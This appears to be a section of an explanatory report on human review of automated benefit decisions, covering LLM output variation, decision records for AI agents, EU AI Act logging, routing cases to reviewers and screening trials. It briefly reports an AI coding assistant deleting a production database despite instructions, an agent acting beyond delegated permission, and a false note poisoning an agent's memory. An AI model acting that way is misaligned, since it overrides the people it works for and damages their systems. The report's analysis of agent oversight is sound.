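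A conventional scoring model usually gives the same score for the same inputs, but a large language model may give different answers. It writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If operators let it select at random among the likely tokens, its answers can be expected to vary. Even when they set its "temperature" to zero, so that it always selects the most likely token, the same input often produces different text.

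The cause is partly rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding is not the whole cause, because many of the individual calculations are repeatable when the shape of the input stays the same. But a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore alter the result for the part-time worker's claim.

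The difference is tiny, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose a model is describing the €750 payment and gives "regular" a probability of 0.4001 and "single" 0.4000 (illustrative figures). A small change in rounding can reverse the order. The rest of the output builds on that word, and a regular payment leads to a different recommendation from a single one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites a study in which longer outputs varied more between runs, which is a concern for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on one set of tests moved by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

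Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The slowdown was about 61.5%. The LLM-42 project enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on how many do. An agency could require repeatability for benefit decisions but not for summaries of meeting notes.

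Even then, an exact rerun requires the same model and software to exist years later, so the agency should store the output when the model produces it. Reruns are better suited to testing what caused a decision. Ren and colleagues suggest repeating a trading decision with and without a suspicious headline, and the agency could similarly run the claim 20 times with an income of €1,650 and 20 times with €900. If the model recommended refusal 19 times in the first set and once in the second, the income figure almost certainly decided the case. If it recommended refusal 11 times out of 20 on identical inputs, the original outcome was close to chance, which gives the claimant a good argument on appeal that doesn't depend on her payslip.

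### When an AI agent handles the claim

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans its own steps and uses other programs to carry them out. Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with an agent that reads the claim form, searches the agency's guidance, queries the tax file, and uses a second agent to draft the letter. Income rule 7 no longer exists, because the agent chooses which income to use. The decision record therefore needs more fields, shown below with illustrative entries.

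| Extra field | Entry for the claim | Fault that someone could find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and prompts | Standing instructions, version 9: "Prefer official data" | The instruction led the agent to discount the form |
| Retrieved documents | Guidance on income, 2024 edition, paragraphs 14 to 16 | The 2026 edition excludes one-off payments |
| Tool calls | Tax file query for October only; result €1,650 | The agent never looked at September, when she earned €900 |
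| Memory | Stored note, read at 09:13: "Claimant under-reports income" | An earlier mistake influenced this case |
| Delegated authority | Head of claims → assessment agent → letter agent; may recommend, may not stop payments | An agent acted beyond its permission |

For retrieved documents, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the passages that reached the model, rather than the collection it could have searched. If an agent read the wrong edition of a guidance manual, a record that it "had access to the guidance manual" would not reveal the error.

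Memory should have its own entry because one bad note can affect many decisions. In the invented trading case that Ren and colleagues follow, a false headline enters an agent's memory on day 1 and contributes to purchases on days 3 and 5. To find both purchases, a reviewer needs a record of each time the agent read the headline, as well as when it was stored. If the agency discovers that the note about under-reporting is false, it can then look up every claim for which the agent read the note.

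Delegated authority is the permission that passes from a person to an agent, and from that agent to the next. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a chain that runs from a human user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool that acts. They propose checking permission at every tool call by asking whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and within what limits. A list of calls isn't enough to establish this because, as Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a trace may contain every call and still not show which actions fell under which delegation.

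In an example record from Darapaneni and colleagues, one agent asks for permission on behalf of another to use a refund tool and pay up to 5,000 rupees. The permission check refuses both because the requesting agent had no right to make payments and so could not pass one on. The record includes the request and the answer, and marks the instruction as coming from retrieved content, meaning text that an agent had read rather than an order from a person. Each handover needs one such entry, which takes fewer than forty lines.

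Most of what an agency stores about an agent may come from the agent itself, which raises the earlier problem of self-description. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes keeping two records. The agent writes one, and three separate programs produce the other by capturing its tool messages, commands and file changes. Another program compares the two and calculates how faithful the agent's account was. This system costs more to build, but an agency that lets an agent stop payments has good reason to build it.

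In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) used one checklist to assess how much existing products store, based on sample traces from six widely used sources, including Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and none fully recorded the agent's reasoning. These figures are only a first indication, because Solozobov used one demonstration example per product, made all the classifications alone, and tested no traces from real deployments. The missing reasoning may also be the least serious gap, if such reasoning is only a claim to test. An agency should worry more about whether it can establish on whose authority an agent acted and under which policy. Solozobov notes that these may be the questions that can't be answered about a July 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database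 despite instructions not to.

A more detailed trace also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer can find what went wrong. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct one decision. They also cite a test in which the researchers' best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Plain fields such as "income used: €1,650, source: tax file" will often be more useful to an appeal reviewer than a long trace.

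Several organisations may have to share the work of keeping these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and the operator of the layer that coordinates the agents keep the trail coherent across organisations. Britain's data protection regulator asked for evidence about AI agents between 8 October and 20 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, lists logging among the subjects and notes that the exercise imposes no obligations yet but will inform the planned statutory code on automated decisions.

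### Logging duties and retention periods

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems such as the agency's to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

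The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those systems must record the period of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A benefits agency has no such list, so it must work out with its provider which events serve the three purposes.

Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. The postponement also covers logging, according to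 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, so the logging duty starts to apply to benefits systems in December 2027.

The words "under its control" may exclude logs from an agency's system that a supplier hosts, because the supplier alone may control them. The supplier could then delete the logs after six months, while a claimant is still waiting for a court date. The agency should settle access and deletion in the contract.

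Six months is also too short for many benefit decisions. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules, but the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. An agency therefore has to justify how long it keeps each kind of record. As an illustration, it might keep technical logs for 12 months, full decision records for three years to cover appeals and court cases, and rows without names or claim numbers for five years to study error rates. It should suspend deletion of records for any claim under appeal.

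None of the three articles requires a benefits agency to store the reviewer's reason, what the screen showed or the letter to the claimant. The duty to assign competent overseers partly fills this gap, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof. It recommends naming the reviewer, specifying that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening and the escalation route, and keeping a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

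Technical standards, such as ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, may eventually supply more detail. According to StandICT.eu's page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. National bodies voted on a draft from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026.

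Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was then at the earlier stage of public enquiry. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft refers to the ISO standard and covers how to choose which events to log and which ones deployers need for monitoring. The European text matters more legally, because a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Neither text was final in June, so a deployer should check their status before writing either into a contract.

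### What the records cost and whom they expose

Storage is the cheapest part of keeping decision records, and the larger costs come from what the records contain. As an illustration, if each record takes 50 kilobytes, the agency's 10,000 monthly claims fill half a gigabyte a month. Full agent traces of 5 megabytes each would fill 50 gigabytes a month, which is still manageable.

Article 5(1)(c) of the UK GDPR, as quoted by the compliance software company NAVEX, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary". The rule requires keeping enough information as well as limiting it, although people usually cite it as a reason to store less. A record that omitted the source of the €1,650 would not be adequate for an appeal. The agency can keep its records both adequate and limited by deciding field by field what to store. It needs the payslip's figures for wages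 and leave pay, but not the bank account number printed beneath them.

Agent traces are harder to trim because they contain whatever the agent read. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests redaction, time limits, or storing a summary of where information came from. Each option can remove a detail that later matters. If a program summarised the payslip as "October pay: €1,650", the appeal reviewer would lose the distinction that decided the case. A sensible approach is to keep the full trace briefly under restricted access, extract the fields an appeal would need, and then delete the rest.

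Suppliers may object that versions, thresholds and scores are trade secrets. SCHUFA similarly described its scoring method to an applicant only in general terms. The agency can keep a record without having to publish it, which resolves much of the conflict. It can store the inputs, score, threshold and version number without holding the model, and the supplier can rerun an old version in front of an independent expert if a court requires it. The agency has to get the supplier's agreement to this before buying the system, because it has little leverage afterwards.

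These records also expose the reviewers. An entry with R-17's identity and the times 10:02 and 10:06 helps an appeal, but a manager can also sort 600 such entries by speed. The Robodebt scheme is a warning that volume targets can weaken checking. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also leave a file open while they do something else, so the times no longer show how long the review took. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Whether ordinary review records trigger that duty is debatable, but an agency would be wise to act as if they did. It can tell reviewers what it records and why, report times for teams, and open an individual's entries only for an appeal, an audit or a specific concern.

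### When reviewers should give reasons

Giving reasons takes reviewers' time, so many deployers will be tempted to require them only when a reviewer overrides the system, since overrides are rarer than agreements and programmers can learn from them. As an illustration, suppose the agency's four reviewers check all 2,000 refusals a month and override 200, and that a written reason takes two minutes. Giving reasons for every decision would take the reviewers about 67 hours a month in total, while giving them only for overrides would take about 7.

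| Who gives a reason | Reasons a month | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 200 | 7 hours | €267 |
| Overrides and a random 10% of confirmations | 380 | 13 hours | €507 |
| Every review | 2,000 | 67 hours | €2,667 |

The least demanding rule makes confirming a decision easier than overriding it. A confirmation takes 12 minutes and an override takes 14, but a reviewer who has to complete 30 cases in six hours has an average of only 12 minutes for each. A reviewer who is unsure about the part-time worker's income can finish on time by confirming the refusal. The rule thus adds two minutes to the action that corrects errors, when automation bias already makes reviewers more likely to agree with the software.

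Recording reasons only for overrides would also leave the 1,800 confirmed refusals unexplained, and those are the decisions claimants will challenge. This agency's reviewers see only refusals, so an override gives the claimant her money and she is unlikely to appeal.

Asking reviewers for reasons in a random sample of confirmations gives auditors something to read and takes little time, but it only slightly reduces the incentive to confirm. With a 10% sample, a confirmation takes an average of 0.2 extra minutes and an override takes two, so the gap shrinks only from 2 minutes to 1.8. Sampling suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions, or approvals that nobody is likely to contest.

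Requiring a reason every time removes the gap. Writing the reasons would take another 67 hours a month, and the agency's reviewers have 480 hours and spend 400 on reviews. They could still paste "Income too high" 1,800 times, and a requirement to write something doesn't by itself make anyone examine a case more closely. A short form is harder to fill in without examining the case if it asks which fact decided the case, which document supports that fact, and how the reviewer resolved any conflict. Reviewers should use the same form for confirmations and overrides.

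The extra €2,667 a month seems worth paying when an agency may be refusing people money they live on. On the part-time worker's claim, R-17 would have had to explain why the tax figure was right and the form was wrong. R-17's real reason was "She probably left something out", and R-17 had no document to cite for it.

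## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The agency's software produces 10,000 outputs a month, and its four reviewers have time to review 2,400 of them, at 12 minutes each. A routing rule determines which claimants' cases they review. The rule can select cases by category (every refusal, for example), by the software's confidence in its output, or by a prediction of where a person would do better than the software.

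### Routing by category

A category rule relies on facts that anyone can check. The agency could send a reviewer every refusal, every decision that is hard to undo, such as stopping the rent payments of a family who may lose their home, or every claim from someone who may struggle to object, such as a person with a severe mental illness. Claimants can understand such a rule, and a programmer can't quietly weaken it by adjusting a number. But a category mostly reflects how much harm an error would do, and is a poor guide to how likely the error is. Of the agency's 2,000 refusals, 1,700 are right, so reviewers who check them all spend most of their time on sound decisions.

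Canada's federal government applies category rules to whole systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns each system an impact level from I to IV. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects, while Level IV decisions tend to have irreversible, perpetual ones. Before June 2025, the directive let software decide alone at Levels I and II but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the latest amendments, dated 24 June 2025, strengthened testing, monitoring and senior accountability. Human involvement still increases with the impact level, but departments should check the current wording.

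Departments determine their level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77. The level depends on the percentage of available risk points a department scores, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may deduct 15% from its risk score.

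That deduction can change whether a person must make the final decision. Suppose the benefits agency were Canadian and scored 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points it would pass the 80% mark, and its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the older text, it would then no longer need a person to make the final decision. Some of the 62 points might come from better data, which prevents errors, but others would come from consultations and privacy paperwork, which don't make any particular refusal more accurate. Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question can lower the level.

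A single level for a whole system is too coarse for deciding which of its cases a person should review. At Level III, an official would make the final decision on all 10,000 claims, including the 8,000 approvals. EDPS (2026) calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is low, but the agency can't tell from that principle which refusals to check first. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a Canadian department from it.

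### Routing by confidence

The oldest alternative is to have the software decline to decide, or "reject", cases where its prediction is uncertain. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's work in 1957, and Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for choosing which cases to reject. Rejecting more cases leaves fewer errors among the rest, so the right number of rejections depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error.

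For a yes-or-no decision, let r be the cost of passing a case to a person divided by the cost of an error. The software decides "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − r, decides "no" if it is below r, and passes everything in between to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of r = 0.2, where the software decides alone if the probability is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

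Suppose a wrong decision costs €400 on average, including both harm to the claimant and public money (like all the agency's figures, this one is illustrative). A review costs €8, so r is 8/400, or 0.02, and the software would decide alone only when the score is below 0.02 or above 0.98. The part-time worker's case would go to a reviewer, because her score is 0.31. If that is her true chance of qualifying, the refusal has a 31% chance of being wrong.

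The score is her actual chance of qualifying only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 31 of every 100 claims that score 0.31 turn out to qualify. The agency can check this by grouping carefully re-examined cases by score and counting how many in each group qualify. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each outcome. The decision model that Chandrasekaran tested had an average gap of 3.4 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy on validation data, which is respectable but larger than the agency's 2% threshold.

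A worse problem with confidence routing is that it misses errors the software makes confidently. Language models often come without a usable confidence score, so engineers ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, generated 20 answers per question with small Qwen models. Agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on mathematics problems but nearly useless on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. Larger models would probably do better, but engineers still need to check how well agreement predicts their accuracy before using it to route cases.

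Querying the software again doesn't help if every answer relies on the same false information. If the part-time worker's leave payment had been €1,500 instead of €750, the software would have used an income of €2,400, and her score might have been 0.01. A larger error in the tax file would have made the software more confident in refusing her, so Chow's rule would not have sent her claim to a reviewer. The agency's rule for conflicting incomes would still have sent it, because that rule doesn't depend on the score.

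Unfamiliar cases also need a separate check. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the evidence supports more than one outcome, from novelty rejection, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A claimant with a new kind of platform income may get a very confident score even if the model's training data included no such income.

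### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule treats the cost of passing a case on as known, and the 2% figure assumes that whoever receives it gets it right. Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. The agency can account for both with five quantities:

- p, the chance that the software's output is wrong;
- d, the catch rate, or share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct;
- f, the false override rate, or share of right outputs that they wrongly change;
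- L, the loss from a wrong decision;
- c, the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss on a case is p·L. A reviewer corrects a wrong output with probability d, which saves p·d·L on average. The output is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer then spoils it with probability f, which costs (1 − p)·f·L. A review is worth its cost when

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

or, rearranged,

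p > (c/L + f) / (d + f).

With d = 0.6, f = 0.02, L = €400 and c = €8, the right-hand side is 0.04 / 0.62, or about 6.5%. A perfect reviewer, with d = 1 and f = 0, would give Chow's 2%, so ordinary human error more than triples the threshold.

Even if reviews were free, they would do more harm than good when the chance that an output is wrong is below f / (d + f), which is 3.2% here. Raising L doesn't change this threshold, because an error that a reviewer introduces does as much harm as one the reviewer removes. An agency that wants people to check very reliable outputs has to reduce false overrides first.

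The threshold also depends heavily on the catch rate, and would rise to 12.5% if the catch rate fell to 0.3. The next section covers what lowers the catch rate, but one cause is in the software. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter security settings produced fewer false matches, but that people found the remaining ones harder to detect. Suppose the agency improved its model so that only 150 of 2,000 refusals were wrong, and the catch rate on those harder errors fell to 0.4. The threshold would then be 9.5%, above the error rate of 7.5%. Reviewing every refusal would cost €16,000 and remove a net 23 errors, which is hard to defend on cost alone.

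Using one value of L for every error is a simplification. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied software that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. They assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when it exceeds 33.3%. If the agency put the cost of a wrong refusal at €1,000 and a wrong approval at €400, its thresholds would be 2.6% for refusals and 10.8% for approvals.

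Those euro figures reflect a judgement about whose losses count, since a wrong approval costs public money and a wrong refusal may cause someone to lose their home. Programmers shouldn't make that judgement by picking a threshold that gives a convenient workload.

### Predicting where a person does better

The catch rate also differs from case to case. Suppose reviewers find 80% of errors when they can compare a payslip with a tax file, but 30% when they have to judge how far an illness limits someone's work. A review is then worthwhile above a 4.9% chance of error for the first kind of case and 12.5% for the second. If the software estimates an 8% chance of error for two claims, one that depends on income and one that depends on illness, only the income claim should be reviewed.

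In learning to defer, developers train a rule to send people the cases where reviewers are expected to do better than the software. They train it on past cases for which they know the software's output, the reviewer's decision and the right answer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also accounts for a reviewer's accuracy rising at first during a run of cases and then falling with fatigue. Chandrasekaran trained a model to answer yes, no or defer, by including examples labelled as having too little evidence for yes or no. That model can learn to recognise ambiguous cases, but somebody has to label the examples, and it predicted deferral less well than yes or no.

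Yu and colleagues found that a learned rule did worse than a simple confidence threshold (Chow's rule) on 1,208 days of river data, although in principle it should do better because it has more information. The learned rule estimated risk from six kinds of signal and ranked errors slightly better than confidence did, but its loss was 0.567 review units a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule. Two learning-to-defer methods had losses of 1.048 and 1.310, which are higher than the loss from having a perfect reviewer check every day.

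The learned estimate had to be accurate near the 1% threshold, but the team had only 1,195 cases to train it on, about 98 of them errors. Ranking cases well isn't enough if the cut-off is in the wrong place. The learned estimate did better than the simple rule on six of the 12 prediction models, so the result doesn't show that learned estimates are worse in general. It suggests that an agency should calibrate its existing scores before paying for a more sophisticated method.

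A special signal helps more when it measures something that confidence doesn't. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) re-scored each candidate as if they belonged to the advantaged group and ranked decisions by how far the score moved. Checking the top 5% found 55% of the candidates who had lost out because of a protected attribute, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. The data were public records standing in for job applications. Barach also defined harm by the same kind of re-scoring that produced the ranking, so the test favoured the method. Even so, checking more decisions about women is evidently a weak approach if the agency can find the decisions that sex changed.

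Any rule that learns from reviews gets the right answer only for cases that a person reviewed. Saketos and colleagues describe how an early run of good results can cause a rule to overestimate accuracy for a group of cases. The rule then stops sending those cases to people, so there are no new reviews to correct the estimate. Their algorithm avoids this by using the lowest plausible accuracy for each group until enough reviews support a higher figure. The agency can also get the missing evidence from its random audit sample.

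### The agency's options compared

When cases are chosen by category, the formula gives a better result if people review refusals, 15% of which are wrong, and leave approvals, 5% of which are wrong, to the software. The comparison with confidence routing assumes that the scores are calibrated and divide each group into uncertain and confident cases. Of the refusals, 800 are uncertain and contain 250 errors, and the other 1,200 contain 50. Of the approvals, 1,000 are uncertain and contain 250 errors, and the other 7,000 contain 150. The table uses the same catch rate and false override rate throughout.

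| Cases reviewed (illustrative) | Reviews a month | Cost | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | €0 | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| All refusals | 2,000 | €16,000 | 180 | 34 | 554 |
| Uncertain cases only | 1,800 | €14,400 | 300 | 26 | 426 |
| All refusals and uncertain approvals | 3,000 | €24,000 | 330 | 49 | 419 |
| All cases | 10,000 | €80,000 | 420 | 186 | 466 |

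Reviewing everything leaves more errors than reviewing 1,800 well-chosen cases, and it costs more than five times as much. The extra errors come from the 7,000 confident approvals, where reviewers correct 90 errors and add 137. According to Yu and colleagues, reviewing a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewers are right more often than the software on that group. The software is right on 97.9% of the confident approvals, and review would lower that to 97.2%.

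Returns diminish if an agency reviews the most valuable cases first. Here, reviewing the 1,800 uncertain cases yields a net 274 corrections. Also reviewing the 1,200 confident refusals costs another €9,600 and yields seven more.

Reviewing only the uncertain cases would miss any claimant whose tax file is badly wrong, because the model refuses those claims confidently. The comparison assumes that the model's scores are calibrated. If its confidence were as uninformative as the Qwen models' agreement on medical questions, most of the advantage over the category rule would disappear. Reviewing uncertain approvals also delays payment to 750 people a month who are entitled to it, unless the agency pays them while it checks.

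A sensible rule therefore combines the approaches. The agency can send people every case with conflicting, missing or unfamiliar data, and then the remaining cases with the largest expected benefit from review. Akhtar and Freeman point out that a reviewer who sees only a probability has no specific reasoning to challenge, so staff should also be free to review any case that looks odd to them.

### Reviews that the law requires

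Suppose one of the 1,200 claimants with a high-confidence refusal asks for a human review. Her refusal has a 4% chance of being wrong, so under the formula the review is worth about €2 and costs €8. The agency still has to provide the review if she has a legal right to it.

The formula adds up losses across everybody, so it can justify not reviewing her case if that helps someone else more. But a right belongs to one person, and the agency can't deny it to her to improve the average result. The 4% is also an estimate by the software whose decision she is disputing. If her tax file contains a large error, the estimate is low because of the error she wants to report. She may also bring a payslip that no reviewer has seen, and then the p and d for an ordinary review don't apply to hers.

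The law also restricts the agency before anyone requests a review. Any refusals it leaves to software are solely automated decisions, and the special rules for those decisions apply even if the error rate is low. The agency should therefore set aside staff time for the reviews the law requires, and use the formula to allocate the rest.

### Why a full schedule produces long waits

The 2,000 refusals arrive at 100 per working day. Three reviewers together clear 90, so the backlog grows by 10 a day, or 200 a month. After six months the backlog is 1,200 claims, and a new one waits more than 13 working days for review. A claimant refused by mistake goes without money during that time.

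If 100 refusals arrive on a normal day, four reviewers who can clear 120 work at 83% of capacity. The spare 17% lets them catch up after busy days. If 160 refusals arrive on a Monday, the reviewers finish 120 and carry over 40. They have room for 20 extra on normal days, so they catch up in two days. If 115 refusals arrived on a normal day, they would have room for only five extra and would need eight days. Quiet days don't make up for this, because reviewers can't save unused hours for later.

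The simplest textbook model of a queue has one reviewer, with random arrivals and random review times. If the reviewer is busy a share u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is u / (1 − u) times the average review time.

| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait at 12 minutes a review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 83% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 9 | 1.8 hours |
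| 95% | 19 | 3.8 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 19.8 hours |

Claimants wait less time than this when four reviewers share a queue, but waits rise in the same way as the reviewers approach full capacity, so small additions to the work can have large effects. If reviewers also spend two minutes writing a reason for every decision, 2,000 refusals take 467 of their 480 hours, or 97% of capacity instead of 83%. The agency then needs a fifth reviewer. At €8 for 12 minutes, a reviewer's month costs €4,800, so the written reasons cost closer to €4,800 than to the €2,667 for the minutes alone.

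Leaving reviewers some slack also changes how the routing rules compare. If reviews don't include written reasons, the agency needs four reviewers to stay at or below 85% of capacity when they check either the refusals or the uncertain cases. It needs six for all refusals plus uncertain approvals, and 20 for every case.

*Learning When to Automate* (2026) describes two ways to manage a review queue. Better automation reduces the number of cases that reach people, and scheduling determines which waiting cases they take next. An agency's reviewers might take claims with rent arrears before claims for a one-off heating grant, even if the grant claims arrived first.

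The agency could also send fewer cases to people when the queue is long. Each extra review then delays everyone behind it, and the agency can add the cost of that delay to c. If the delay costs €10, the threshold rises from 6.5% to 10.5%. Saketos and colleagues derive a rule of this kind. In their simulations, it generally cost much less than rules that ignored the queue, except when experts answered every case immediately and no queue formed. They assume that the experts are always right, which makes review more valuable than it would be at the agency.

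A review threshold that changes with the length of the queue suits customer support better than benefits. Two claimants whose decisions have the same 8% chance of error would get different treatment because one applied in a quiet week. A backlog also can't excuse the agency from reviews that the law requires. For refusals, hiring another reviewer is a better response to a growing queue. If the agency does use a changing threshold, its decision records need to include the queue length as well as the threshold.

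### What a second reviewer adds

An agency that can afford it might have two people check each refusal. The effect depends on how the agency combines their answers. The figures in the table are for reviewers who work independently, each with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 2%.

| Arrangement for 2,000 refusals (illustrative) | Reviews | Cost | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left of 700 |
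|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2,000 | €16,000 | 180 | 34 | 554 |
| Second reviewer checks what the first confirmed | 3,786 | €30,300 | 252 | 67 | 515 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to a change | 4,000 | €32,000 | 108 | 1 | 593 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 4,211 | €33,700 | 194 | 2 | 508 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before changing an outcome is worse than having one reviewer, because a wrong refusal stands if either of them misses the error. Letting either reviewer change the outcome raises the catch rate to 84%, since both miss an error only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, but it nearly doubles the false overrides. Having a third person settle disagreements gives the best result and adds almost no wrong payments.

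The threshold formula shows why the gains from a second review are small. The first reviewer confirms 1,786 refusals, of which 120 are wrong. That is an error rate of 6.7%, down from 15% before the first review and barely above the 6.5% at which a review is worth its cost. The second review removes a net 39 errors at about €370 each, and each error removed prevents a loss of €400.

It makes more sense to send only uncertain refusals for a second review. In the first review, reviewers confirm 639 of the agency's 800 uncertain refusals, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewing those 639 again removes a net 49 errors for €5,100, or about €104 per error.

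All these figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent, but often they aren't. Two people who see the same tax figure and no payslip will probably make the same mistake. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first missed, the threshold is 12.5% and a second check of every confirmed refusal isn't worth the money. A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer isn't independent either, and they can infer that answer if their queue contains only confirmed refusals.

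Breast cancer screening has long relied on double review. In Germany, two radiologists read each set of images separately, and if either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a senior colleague. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that even with this process, the German programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some cancers can't be seen on the images, so adding more readers would not find them.

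### Results from systems in use

Screening also provides the best measurements of using scores to send cases to people. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged images it classified as clearly normal and left uncertain ones to the radiologists. If a radiologist judged images normal that the software had classified as highly suspicious, it showed an alert requesting a second look.

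Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 204 of those. The software used its confidence to check the radiologists' decisions. Benefit agencies rarely consider this use, but an agency's model could similarly flag a reviewer's decision that looks very unlikely to be right.

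The images that the software tagged as normal show what happens when people review outputs that are almost always correct. Among 154,891 such examinations, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven across the whole software group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those images, the detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% below the control group's. Whether to skip these readings depends on how one weighs 20 women with cancer against 1,905 recalls, and the count of 20 omits any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

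In this observational study, radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and the team, which included staff of the company that makes it, had to correct for those choices statistically. Stronger evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned women at random. Its software scored each examination for risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk examinations while one read the others. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial covered 105,915 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.0 with standard double reading, and the software reduced reading work by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that an earlier analysis of 80,033 women was less conclusive, with 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it.

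The number of women who develop cancer between screenings, after an all-clear, is a better test than the number of cancers detected, because the extra detections could simply be harmless cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer cancers between screenings in the software group. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no worse, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

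Denmark's national programme, which did not use random assignment, reported a similar pattern. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and readers had a third less work.

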